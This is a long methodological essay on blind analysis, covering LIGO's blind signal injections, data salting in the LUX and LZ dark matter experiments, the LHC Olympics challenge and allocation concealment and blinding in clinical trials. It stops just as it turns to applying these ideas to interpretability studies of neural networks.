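LIGO looks for gravitational waves, ripples in space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. Its detectors in Washington State and Louisiana each have two arms about two and a half miles long, and they measure changes in the arms' length smaller than the width of a proton. Nobody detected a gravitational wave directly until 2015, so before then LIGO's physicists had never had to decide whether a signal was real.

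The easiest way to fake a signal is to add it to the recorded data. Evans (2015) describes a more thorough method, in which a device called an actuator pushes a mirror at the end of a detector arm to imitate the effect of a wave. Physicists do this openly to test and calibrate the detectors. For a blind injection, they use a control channel that is off-limits to the analysts.

The secrecy of a blind injection depends on trust, because each detector records about 200,000 channels of data and traces of the injection remain in them. According to the slides *LIGO Virgo firedrills*, analysts had to follow an honour code not to read the injection channels. A LIGO document calls the injections "only blind by convention", since any member willing to break the rules could find them.

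LIGO tried blind injections in 2007. GWOSC's *S5 Burst Hardware Injections*, a page in the public archive of gravitational-wave data, lists a test on 29 August in which an error put the Louisiana detector out of operation. On 22 September the injection team put a single fake signal into all three of LIGO's instruments (Washington then had two). The sociologist Harry Collins watched physicists argue about this "Equinox Event" for 18 months. His book *Gravity's Ghost* (Collins 2011) describes it as a small, simultaneous jump in the output of both sites. The physicists saw the jump easily and spent most of their effort deciding whether it could count as a discovery.

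The 2007 injections also show why a key holder needs good records. GWOSC's *S5 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists the fake signals that imitated mergers of stars or black holes. In early 2026, the archive added two missing blind-injection tests to the list. Researchers searching the old data again had at first mistaken one of them for a real merger of two neutron stars.

### The Big Dog

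LIGO has published its own account of a second exercise, which it ran with Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. The analysts agreed in advance that a few members could secretly inject any number of signals, including none, during an observing run from July 2009 to October 2010. The details went into an envelope, which the collaborations would open after the searches were complete. If it was empty, they would submit their paper as it stood, so the analysts had good reason to treat any signal as real.

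On 16 September 2010, software picked up a strong signal within about a minute of its arrival. Jonah Kanner, then a graduate student, recalls in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* that a text message from the alert system woke him at 2:40 a.m. The signal rose in frequency, as expected when two dense objects spiral into each other. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists called it the Big Dog. They alerted several telescopes, which photographed that part of the sky, but the images showed no afterglow.

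The analysts then spent six months trying to explain the signal away. They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence only once in 7,000 years, and they could not think of a fault that would affect detectors thousands of kilometres apart at the same time. They also estimated the objects' masses, distance and position. They wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection, and a separate committee checked the work. The collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

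The analysts had found the right event at the right time, but they seemed to have got some details wrong. They had concluded that two black holes were merging in Canis Major, whereas the envelope listed a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky. Within hours they discovered that the mistakes were in the injection software, which used an outdated formula for the shape of the wave and had a sign error that reversed the signal in one detector. Once the analysts accounted for both errors, they recovered the right values. The organisers of a blind test therefore have to check the signals they inject as carefully as they check the analysis.

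One of LIGO's search methods did not report the planted signal as a detection. Hayama (2011) reports that in this search, which looks for short bursts of any shape, noise was expected to produce such an event about once in 3.3 years, short of the detection threshold of once in 8 years. The figure of 7,000 years came from a different search, which compares the data with calculated shapes of merger signals.

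Blind injections can also cast doubt on real signals. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in 2015, its physicists immediately checked whether someone had planted it. The injection software wasn't ready, and they found no trace of an injection, but they considered whether someone could have hacked the equipment. LIGO made no blind injections in that observing run and planned none for later ones.

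### Salting in LUX

The LUX experiment searched for dark matter with a tank of liquid xenon deep underground in South Dakota. Like the CDMSlite team, its physicists salted their data instead of hiding a signal box. According to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, they needed to see all the data to find the few stray particles that got past the shielding.

A particle that hits a xenon atom produces a flash of light and frees some electrons, which drift upwards and produce a second flash. The ratio of the flashes' sizes shows whether the particle hit the atom's nucleus, as dark matter would, or its electrons, as most background radiation does. To make a fake event, the LUX team took real flashes from calibration data they had set aside and paired them so that the ratio matched a hit on a nucleus. The 2019 thesis *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* reports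 roughly 100 fake events.

*Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team kept the analysts from guessing which events were fake. A random procedure set the rate of fakes and the three parameters of their energy distribution. Someone outside the collaboration kept the list of when the fakes occurred, and the analysts had to define their selection criteria and statistical models before formally requesting it.

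After removing the fakes, the physicists noticed two kinds of spurious event among the remaining events. In one kind, about 80% of the light from the first flash had reached a single sensor, which would not happen if the flash came from the liquid. They added two selection criteria, tuned only on calibration data, that would each keep more than 99% of genuine signals. By the standard of Junk and Lyons, the analysis was no longer fully blind, but Akerib and colleagues disclose the change and the reason for it. Salting may have delayed the discovery of these events, because an analyst who saw something odd could not rule out that it was a fake.

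Fakes also have to be believable. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) identifies this requirement as the main drawback of salting. If analysts can recognise the fakes, they are no longer blind, and if the fakes are easier to detect than real signals, the experiment will look more sensitive than it is. Analysts can know the salting method and still be blind, however. In the third run of CDMSlite, the team developed its salting procedure openly and hid only the settings. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) reports that the number of fakes turned out to be 393.

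### One fake in LZ, and an event that was not salt

LZ, the larger successor to LUX, needs far fewer fakes because it expects so few events. In *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering*, Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues (2025) looked for light dark matter and for neutrinos from the Sun, which produce similar signals. Some of their fakes imitated dark matter, and others, added to the last 59% of the data, imitated neutrinos.

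The team set the rate so that there was a 90% chance that between zero and three fakes would pass the selection, which implies an average of a little under two and about a one-in-six chance of none. Uson (2026) says that they matched the rate to the random variation in the expected number of neutrinos. The analysts couldn't tell from the total whether it contained any fakes, and they had no reason to assume that any particular event was fake.

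The reveal showed that one of the 20 events that had passed every selection criterion was fake, which left 19. The team expected about 6.6 accidental events, in which two unrelated flashes look like a pair, so removing the fake reduced the apparent neutrino signal from about 13 events to about 12. The evidence for neutrinos was 4.5 sigma, and the physicists found no sign of dark matter.

The fake therefore made little difference to the result. It also provided little information about the detector's sensitivity, which the team measured using much larger sets of calibration data. But salting made the analysts judge each event on its merits, because any of the 20 might have been planted.

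LZ announced an event in September 2026 that did not have this protection. SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) describes a single event that physicists struggle to explain as background. Known backgrounds would produce something this striking about 0.5% of the time, which corresponds to 2.6 sigma. The event appeared when the team extended its search to higher energies than it had examined before in that data set. *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026) gives the event's energy as 248 keV, near the top of a search range that ends at about 270 keV.

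The event LZ.230616 is named for the date it occurred, 16 June 2023 (Fernandez, *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter*, 2026). Salting in that run began on 3 July (Cottle, 2025). Judging by these dates, the event was not a fake, and the analysts could have known that while they were studying it. They spent months looking for a background that could explain it, and the collaboration does not claim to have found dark matter. Rick Gaitskell, LZ's spokesperson, said that with only one event "we don’t want to get ahead of ourselves" (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *LZ Sees Surprising Result in Search for Dark Matter*, 2026).

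### The LHC Olympics

Mock-data challenges can test many methods on the same data. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to find unknown particles in simulated collisions like those at the Large Hadron Collider. The organisers gave entrants practice data with labelled examples of one kind of signal, then three "black boxes" of about a million collisions each. Entrants had to say whether each box contained a new particle and, if so, describe it. The organisers could not take part in the blind contest.

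Box 1 contained 834 collisions that produced a new particle with a mass of 3.823 TeV, about 4,000 times the mass of a proton. The organisers chose the number of these collisions so that the signal would not stand out in a simple search. Of nine blind entries, four gave the right mass, either within their stated error or to within 0.2 TeV. Only one of those four also got the particle's other properties right.

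Box 2 had no signal, but four of the five entries reported a new particle, at 4.2, 4.6, 4.8 and 5 TeV. All four were at high masses, where there are few collisions and chance clusters are easier to mistake for a particle.

Box 3 contained a particle with a mass of 4.2 TeV that could decay in two ways. The organisers had chosen the number of each kind of decay so that an analysis that found only one kind would not show a significant excess. None of the five entries found the particle. Four described something else, and one reported no signal.

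The results for individual methods show why a blank, a data set with nothing planted in it, is useful. A method based on principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data, got the mass in Box 1 right to within its stated error, but then reported a particle in Box 2, which was the blank. Another method, which used a type of neural network, also reported a particle in Box 2 and found nothing in Box 3. If the organisers had used only Box 1, the first method would have looked like one of the best.

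After the organisers revealed the contents of Box 1, three methods that had missed the particle reported a signal in roughly the right place. Their developers may have improved the methods, but they already knew the answer, so these results are much weaker evidence than the blind ones.

Like LIGO's injection team, the organisers made a mistake. One of their simulation settings created a bump in the ordinary background of Box 1. A team searching by hand correctly flagged the bump as an anomaly but mistook it for the new particle.

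### Why blanks are necessary

Planted signals test only whether a method detects signals that are present. A program that always reports a signal would find every planted one and still be useless. To measure how often a method raises false alarms, researchers also have to run it on blanks, which are samples known to contain no signal.

A few tests leave both rates very uncertain. If a method finds the only signal it is tested on, as LIGO's analysts did in 2010, its true detection rate could still be as low as 5%, because a method with that rate would succeed on a single test one time in twenty. If the nine entries for Box 1 are treated as independent tries, their four successes are compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 79%.

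The same is true of blanks. Suppose a method raises no false alarms on 20 independent blanks. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^20. The highest rate that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The method could therefore still raise a false alarm on up to about 14% of blanks. Testing 59 blanks with no false alarms would lower this limit to 5%, and testing 299 would lower it to 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of blanks gives a quick estimate of the limit.

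A false-alarm rate of 14% matters a great deal if real signals are rare. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 data sets, 100 of which contain a signal, with a method that detects 90% of signals. They will find 90 signals, but they will also report false ones in 126 of the other 900 data sets, so more than half of their reports will be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would make only 9 false reports. The same calculation applies to batches of collisions and to language models that may contain a planted behaviour.

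The five entries for Box 2 do not give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate because they are all based on the same box. An unlucky cluster of events could have caused false alarms in several of them at once. Kasieczka and colleagues would have needed many empty boxes to measure each method's false-alarm rate.

Physicists often avoid this expense by making blanks out of real data. Gravitational waves travel at the speed of light and cross the distance between LIGO's detectors in about a hundredth of a second. If analysts shift one detector's recording by much more than that and compare it with the other's, any match must be a coincidence. According to Hayama's slides, the general search shifted 24.9 days of data in 200 different ways, which produced the equivalent of 13.1 years of blanks. It estimated one false alarm in 3.3 years, which means that about four noise events in those blanks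 were at least as strong as the Big Dog.

LZ does something similar. Electrons take at most about a millisecond to drift to the top of the tank, so two flashes further apart than that cannot come from the same particle. The physicists count such pairs to estimate how many accidental pairs they will find among the events that look genuine.

These blanks include quirks of the equipment that a simulation might leave out. But the method requires a physical reason why part of the data cannot contain a signal. Without one, data with no planted signal might still contain a real one, so an apparent false alarm could be a discovery.

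### Signals nobody thought to plant

The main limit of planted signals is that they test only for the kinds of signal someone thought to plant. That person also chooses their strength, so a detection rate measured on strong signals may not apply to weak ones. Kasieczka and colleagues ran the LHC Olympics, a challenge to find signals hidden in "black boxes" of simulated collider data, and found it difficult to make the boxes hard enough to require new methods but easy enough to solve.

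LIGO recognised this limit after the Big Dog exercise. It wrote that the first real detection might look nothing like the fake one, and could be a burst from a collapsing star, a steady wave from a spinning neutron star, or something nobody had anticipated. The first real signal came from a merger of two black holes, so LIGO had practised on the right kind of event. If it had been an unfamiliar kind of burst, the physicists would have had to rely on the general search, which had not detected the Big Dog.

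The LHC Olympics provides more direct evidence. Four of nine entries found the particle in Box 1, which decayed in the same way as the one in the practice data. Nobody found the particle in Box 3, which decayed differently. Box 3 was also harder for other reasons, including that its particle decayed in two ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to unfamiliarity. Even after the organisers revealed what Box 3 contained, no one reported finding the particle.

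## Concealment and blinding in clinical trials

Physicists mainly have to guard against their own expectations. In a clinical trial, the patients and the doctors and nurses who treat them have expectations too. Bias can enter before there are any data to analyse, when a doctor decides whom to enrol, and later when patients describe how they feel or someone judges whether they have improved.

Randomisation, allocation concealment and blinding are safeguards for different stages of a trial, and readers often confuse them. Randomisation assigns each patient's treatment by chance. Allocation concealment keeps whoever enrols patients from knowing the next assignment until the patient has enrolled. Blinding starts only after enrolment and hides the treatment from people such as the patients. A trial that compares surgery with exercise can conceal every assignment until the patient has enrolled,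 even though the patients then find out which treatment they got.

### A doctor who can read the next assignment

Randomisation takes the choice of treatment away from the doctor. If doctors chose, they might give a new drug mainly to patients who seem strong enough to tolerate it, and those patients would probably have done better anyway. When chance decides, the groups differ only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

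Allocation concealment protects the earlier decision of whether to enrol a particular patient now. Suppose a trial of a worthless drug has 200 patients, 40 of them frail, and half of the frail patients and 10% of the others will die during the trial. With fair randomisation, each group of 100 has about 20 frail patients and 18 deaths. Now suppose the doctor can read the list of assignments. When the next assignment is the drug and the next patient is frail, he worries about side effects and asks the patient to come back in a week, when the next assignment is the placebo. He does this ten times, and sturdier patients take those places in the drug group.

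The drug group now has 10 frail patients and 14 deaths, and the placebo group 30 frail patients and 22 deaths. The doctor only wanted to be kind to frail patients, but the drug now seems to have prevented more than a third of the deaths. Blinding everyone after assignment would not help, because the groups differed from the start and the difference in deaths is real. If the doctor had instead steered frail patients towards a drug he believed in, he could have made a useful drug look worthless.

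Sealed envelopes may not hide the list of treatment assignments, because doctors can open them early or hold them up to a strong light. A key holder, such as a central computer or telephone service, is safer because it releases an assignment only after the doctor has irrevocably registered the patient.

A doctor may also work out the next assignment without seeing the list. Organisers often randomise in blocks to keep the groups the same size, so that two of every four patients receive the drug and two the placebo. A doctor who knows what the first three patients received can predict what the fourth will get. If the first two received the same treatment, which happens in a third of blocks, he can predict the third as well. On average he can predict one assignment in three with certainty. Organisers can make this harder by varying the size of the blocks at random, or by blinding the doctor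 so that he doesn't know what earlier patients received.

Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical evidence of bias*, tried to measure how much poor concealment matters. They compared the odds ratios of 250 trials of treatments in pregnancy and childbirth, taken from 33 meta-analyses, each combining the results of several trials of the same question. The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A ratio of 1 means the treatment made no difference, and a lower ratio favours the treatment. In the invented trial, fair randomisation would give a ratio of 1, but the doctor's interference gives (14/86)/(22/78), or 0.58.

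Schulz and colleagues found that trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41% compared with trials that reported adequate concealment. That would turn a ratio of 1 into 0.59, almost exactly the effect the doctor produced by postponing ten patients. Trials that did not explain how they had concealed assignments exaggerated the odds ratio by 30%. Trials that were not double-blind exaggerated it by 17%, so concealment seemed to matter more than blinding. The researchers adjusted the concealment figures for other aspects of trial quality, but they could not rule out that careless trials differ from careful ones in ways they had not recorded.

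### Who can be blinded

Patients who know which treatment they are getting may behave differently and give different answers. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a review article, they may follow instructions less closely, look for other treatments outside the trial, or judge the treatment by what they expected from it. Patients who know they are in the control group are also more likely to drop out than those who got the new treatment. According to the article, no statistical method can reliably remove these biases afterwards.

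Nurses, doctors and therapists can bias a trial by giving one group more attention or extra treatment. Outcome assessors, the people who judge whether patients have improved, can bias it by giving some patients the benefit of the doubt. The statisticians who analyse the data can make choices that favour the hoped-for result, just as physicists can. To prevent this, trial organisers can give the statisticians data with the groups labelled only A and B, or with the labels scrambled.

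Blinding statisticians is the practice most similar to blind analysis in physics, but there is little medical evidence about it. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding and found only one with usable data on statisticians. That study showed no effect, but the result was very uncertain. None of the 47 studies examined the effect of blinding the people who write the paper.

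Blinding patients is easy if the treatment is a pill, because a manufacturer can make a placebo that looks the same. It is much harder with surgery, psychotherapy or dental braces. Assessors are often easier to blind because they need not be present during treatment. Staff can ask patients not to mention their treatment, then have someone from another department examine them. Assessors can also judge photographs of wounds or X-rays without knowing whose they are. People who rate the features of a neural network could similarly work without knowing where each feature came from.

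A treatment can leave visible traces that unblind the assessors. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) excluded trials in which this had clearly happened, for example because X-rays showed a ceramic material used only in the experimental treatment.

*Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a 2026 review, covers 52 trials in a field that can rarely blind patients. Of these, 44 reported blinded assessors, including all 18 trials whose main outcome was an assessor's rating, but five of those 18 did not explain how they kept the assessors blind. Another 26 trials relied on questionnaires that patients filled in themselves. In those trials the patient is in effect the assessor, so blinding the person who collects the forms does little.

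Other fields were slower to blind assessors. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 258 trials that four leading medical journals published in 2010. In 152 of them, some patients or staff knew the treatment assignments, and 125 of those needed someone to assess the outcome. Few of these 125 trials reported blinding the assessor.

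### The same patients, judged twice

The most direct way to measure an assessor's bias is to have two assessors judge the same patients and tell only one of them who received which treatment. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001; first published in 1994) describes a Canadian trial that did this with multiple sclerosis patients. One group received an immune-suppressing drug by drip and a steroid. A second received both drugs as pills, along with plasma exchange, in which a machine removes and replaces the liquid part of the blood. A third received a fake plasma exchange and placebo medicines. At each visit, a blinded and an unblinded neurologist examined every patient.

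The blinded neurologists judged neither treatment better than the placebo, but the unblinded ones judged that the patients who had plasma exchange were doing better after 6, 12 and 24 months. If the trial had used only unblinded neurologists, the investigators might have concluded that plasma exchange worked. The patients' own beliefs don't seem to explain the result, because among those who had the real or the fake plasma exchange, the ones who guessed their treatment correctly did about as well as the others.

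This is only one trial, though people often cite it as proof that assessors need blinding. Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that the bias was not consistent over time and appeared with only one of the two treatments. They searched for all trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They also blinded the team members who rated how much personal judgement each outcome involved, by giving them copies of the papers with the relevant results blanked out.

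"Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes" compared blinded and unblinded assessors in 21 trials with 4,391 patients. For each trial, it divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessors by the one from the blinded assessors, so a ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessors saw a larger benefit. The average ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. The ratios for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in 15 of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were more optimistic.

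Unblinded assessors recorded fewer treatment failures than blinded assessors, especially among patients who had received the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer in the treated groups (421 against 649) and 18% fewer in the control groups (563 against 686).

In the typical trial with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on about 78% of patients, and most of their disagreements cancelled out. Changing the unblinded verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias in the typical trial. In a hypothetical trial with two groups of 100 patients, a blinded assessor finds 20 unhealed wounds in each group, so the odds ratio is 1. An unblinded assessor makes the same judgements, except that they count six of the unhealed wounds in the treated group as healed. The odds ratio becomes (14/86)/(20/80), or 0.65. The two assessors agree on 97% of patients even though one is badly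 biased, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that assessors are unbiased.

Researchers can similarly test the effect of blinding patients by randomly assigning a trial's patients to a blinded or an unblinded part. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 12 such trials, in which the clearest bias appeared in trials of complementary medicine. Unblinded patients exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. If patients' pain scores typically differ from the average by 20 points on a 100-point scale, that is about 11 points.

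### Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so researchers who want a larger sample have to compare different trials, as Schulz and colleagues did. The largest careful attempt to separate the effects of blinding different people is the MetaBLIND study, by Moustgaard and colleagues. They started with all 1,042 reviews that Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published or updated over about a year. From these they took 142 meta-analyses that included both blinded and unblinded trials, with a total of 1,153 trials.

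The researchers expected unblinded trials to exaggerate benefits. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, however, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). For patients reporting their own outcomes it was 0.91, with a much wider interval (0.61 to 1.34) because only 33 of the 132 trials had blinded the patients. Blinding staff made no visible difference either. The bias was not larger for outcomes that required more judgement. The estimate for the most subjective outcomes, 1.10, was slightly in the opposite direction, though very imprecise.

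The MetaBLIND study, by Moustgaard and colleagues, found a smaller effect of poor concealment than Schulz and colleagues had. It estimated that poor concealment exaggerated treatment effects by about 10%, but its intervals included the possibility of no exaggeration.

Pitre and colleagues combined the MetaBLIND results with those of other studies. In studies that compared different trials, trials without blinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 18%, and trials without blinded patients by 15%. The estimate for trials that blinded neither patients nor staff was 10%, but the interval included zero. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low because nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias. Few had adjusted for allocation concealment, for example. The only adjusted estimate for assessors showed no exaggeration, and it came from one study with the same numbers of trials and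 meta-analyses as MetaBLIND.

The table shows the main estimates for assessors of yes-or-no outcomes.

| Source | What it compares | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Two assessments within each trial | 21 | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Two assessments within each trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
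| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |

The MetaBLIND row includes some outcomes measured on a scale, which Moustgaard and colleagues converted to odds ratios. An average exaggeration of about 10% would lie within all four intervals. This is not a proper estimate, because the studies overlap and average over different kinds of trial, but it suggests that the studies disagree less than their headline results imply.

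*Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018) examined 540 dental trials. Estimated benefits were 0.19 standard deviations larger in trials that blinded neither patients nor assessors. The difference was 0.12 for unblinded patients and 0.06 for unblinded assessors, though the 0.06 difference could easily be due to chance.

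Blinding may also affect what trials find about side effects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, started with 10,069 trials but compared blinded and unblinded trials only if they tested the same drug at the same dose against the same kind of control. The odds ratio for harm was 32% lower when participants were not blinded, so the drugs looked safer. The result was the same when staff were not blinded, but blinding assessors made no difference.

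This is surprising, because people who know they are taking a drug might be expected to notice more side effects. Xu and colleagues suggest that unblinded patients may have stopped taking the drug or switched to another, and that staff may have given them extra treatment. The strict matching also left only 82 trials in the comparison of participant blinding, 26 of them unblinded. MetaBLIND offers weak support for the same pattern. In its 20 meta-analyses of harms, the ratio for trials that were not double-blind was 0.64, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 1.04.

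### Why the two kinds of comparison can disagree

When a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients in one trial, the treatment and doctors are also the same. Any of these can differ across trials, which can imitate or hide the effect of blinding. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. Some of the bias that earlier studies attributed to unblinded assessors may therefore have come from doctors who could predict the next assignment.

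Differences between trials can also hide the bias caused by a lack of blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues give the example of trials that imitate ordinary practice, enrolling many kinds of patient and not checking closely whether they take their medicine. Such trials may be less likely to be blinded and may also find smaller benefits. If the lack of blinding exaggerates the benefit by 15% and the looser conditions reduce it by about the same amount, blinded and unblinded trials will produce similar results.

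Adjusting for known differences helps only if researchers have identified the right ones. Earlier studies found that poor concealment had a larger effect when the outcome was subjective. In theory this shouldn't happen, because a doctor who keeps frail patients out of the drug group changes the number of deaths at least as much as the pain scores. The finding suggests that the studies had not separated the effect of poor concealment from that of something else, such as poor blinding.

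Mistakes in classifying trials also make blinding look less important. Many papers don't say who was blinded. MetaBLIND generally classified a placebo-controlled drug trial as blinded for everyone if it was described as double-blind, although doctors use that term inconsistently. Suppose that unblinded assessors make the odds ratio 36% too low, and that the assessors in half of the supposedly blinded trials knew the assignments. The average odds ratio in the "blinded" trials would also be too low, by a factor of √0.64 = 0.8. Comparing the two sets of trials would give 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, so the bias would seem to be 20%.

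MetaBLIND could include only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials. This leaves out subjects in which everyone considers blinding essential, where blinding may have the greatest effect.

Comparisons within a trial also have weaknesses. Trials with two sets of assessors are rare, and investigators may be more likely to pay for them when they already suspect bias. The two assessors may also differ in more than their knowledge of the treatment. One may be a nurse and the other a doctor, or one may see the wound and the other a photograph. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked the trials they studied for five such problems, and none was free of all five. An unblinded assessor may also behave differently knowing that a blinded colleague will examine the same patient.

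Even so, comparisons within trials are better evidence that the bias exists, because the most obvious alternative explanations don't apply to them. But they are a poor guide to its size in an ordinary trial. Moustgaard and colleagues reach a similarly cautious conclusion from their own results and recommend that trials continue to use blinding where they can.

### Patients who work out what they received

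A blinded trial can become unblinded while it is running. In functional unblinding, participants or assessors work out the assignment from the treatment's effects. If a drug causes a dry mouth, for example, patients can use the presence or absence of that symptom to guess whether they are taking the drug or the placebo.

This was one of the problems with Lykos Therapeutics' application to use MDMA, also known as ecstasy, to treat post-traumatic stress disorder in the United States. Lykos had run two late-stage trials. All the participants received the same psychotherapy, during which some took MDMA and others an inactive placebo. In the second trial, which had 104 participants, symptom scores fell by an average of 23.7 points with MDMA and 14.8 with the placebo, on a scale from 0 to 80.

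The assessors in these trials interviewed participants by video and did not know what anyone had taken. But MDMA strongly affects mood and perception, and about 94% of the MDMA group and 75% of the placebo group correctly guessed which they had received. The therapists, who spent hours with each participant, could probably tell as well. The assessors based their scores on what participants told them, so blinding the assessors could not remove the effects of participants' own hopes. Participants who realised they had received the placebo may also have been disappointed, which could have made their symptoms improve less.

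In June 2024, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the MDMA treatment to be effective. The FDA declined to approve it in August and asked for another late-stage trial. Reviewers also had concerns besides functional unblinding, such as incomplete records of the drug's effects. Because of the unblinding, nobody can tell how much of the 8.9-point difference came from the drug and how much from knowing who had taken it, but that doesn't mean the drug is ineffective.

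One remedy is an active placebo, a substance that produces sensations similar to the treatment's but should not treat the disease. Finding one is difficult if the sensations are as distinctive as those of MDMA, or if they are part of how the treatment is supposed to work. Another remedy is to use outcomes that depend less on what patients say, but there may be few of these for psychiatric conditions.

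### Measuring whether blinding held

Investigators can ask patients which treatment they think they received. They then need a way to tell knowledge from lucky guesses. The best-known measures are the James index and the Bang index. The James index combines all the groups into one number from 0, if everyone guesses correctly, to 1, if everyone answers "don't know". Random guessing gives 0.5. The Bang index is separate for each group:

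Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone asked.

It is 1 if everyone in the group guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly.

The index for one group can be misleading on its own. Suppose that a trial has 50 people in each group, and that in both groups 30 think they got the drug, 10 think they got the placebo and 10 don't know. The index is (30 − 10)/50 = 0.4 for the drug group and (10 − 30)/50 = −0.4 for the placebo group. People in both groups tended to believe they had received the drug, so their answers can't be used to tell who got which treatment. Someone who saw only the drug group's index might think that many people in that group had worked it out.

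In the MDMA trial, by contrast, most people in both groups guessed their treatment correctly. Even if everyone else guessed wrongly, the index was at least 0.88 in the MDMA group and 0.5 in the placebo group. Most trials can't be checked this way. Xu and colleagues found only 11 trials in their database that reported how often people guessed correctly. The median was 59% in the treated groups, with a range of 11% to 86%, and about 50% in the control groups.

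A high index doesn't prove that unblinding biased the result, since patients may guess correctly because the treatment worked. Someone whose pain has gone will reasonably think she received the real drug. If investigators ask only at the end, they cannot separate these guesses from ones based on side effects. It helps to ask early, before the treatment could have had much benefit, and to ask people why they made their guess. Noseworthy and colleagues used a more directly relevant test, checking whether those who guessed correctly had different outcomes. This is still only a partial test, since patients who guess correctly may differ from the others in other ways.

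### What trial reports have to disclose

Many medical journals ask authors to follow CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials. The 2025 version is a checklist of 30 items that covers randomisation, allocation concealment and blinding separately. Authors must report who produced the random sequence, how they did it, and any restrictions, such as blocks and their size. They must describe how they implemented the sequence, for example with a central computer or sealed opaque containers, and any steps they took to hide it until each patient was assigned. They must also say whether the people who enrolled patients or assigned treatments had access to the sequence. Readers can use these details to judge whether a doctor could have known the next assignment.

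The checklist requires authors to say who was blinded after assignment, such as participants, care providers, outcome assessors or data analysts, so calling a trial double-blind is not enough. They must also explain how they achieved the blinding and how similar the treatments were. A separate item requires them to say where readers can find the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan, so that readers can check whether the analysis changed after the investigators saw the results.

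These rules cover only reporting, so a trial that blinds nobody can comply with all of them by reporting that. The 2001 version of CONSORT also included a request to report any evaluation of whether the blinding succeeded, but the 2010 revision dropped it, partly because people may guess the treatment assignment correctly only because the treatment works.

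## What blinding requires, and whether a study of a neural network provides it

Physicists and trial designers hide different things in different ways, but their methods depend on the same conditions. Anyone who wants to bring blinding into interpretability research has to show that these conditions also hold for the study of a neural network. There are five:

1. There is a fact to find that does not depend on the analyst.
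2. Someone can withhold the outcome and still leave the analyst enough to work with.
3. Someone other than the analyst holds the key.
4. The analyst fixes the rules before anyone uses the key.
5. The analyst cannot work out the outcome from what is still visible.

The table shows what supplies each condition in a search for a rare kaon decay and in a drug trial.

| Condition | Kaon search | Drug trial |
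|---|---|---|
| A fact to find | The rate of the decay | The difference the drug makes to patients' outcomes |
| Enough left to work with | Events outside the box, simulations, ordinary decays | Everything about the patients except their treatment |
| A key holder | Software or a separate team | A central computer or a pharmacist |
| Rules fixed in advance | Selection criteria and the border of the signal region | The protocol and the statistical analysis plan |
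| No way to work out the outcome | Events outside the box don't show what is inside it | The placebo looks and feels like the drug |

These conditions can be partly met. E871's physicists hid the signal region from themselves, and most participants in the MDMA trial worked out what they had taken. Blinding protects less when the conditions are only partly met, and it can fail completely if one of them is missing.

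Suppose a researcher runs a typical circuit study to learn how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". She writes 300 prompts with the same structure and different names. She uses 200 of them, chosen at random, to look for the responsible attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. She then tests her circuit on the other 100 prompts, and it produces the right name.

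### Is there one answer to find?

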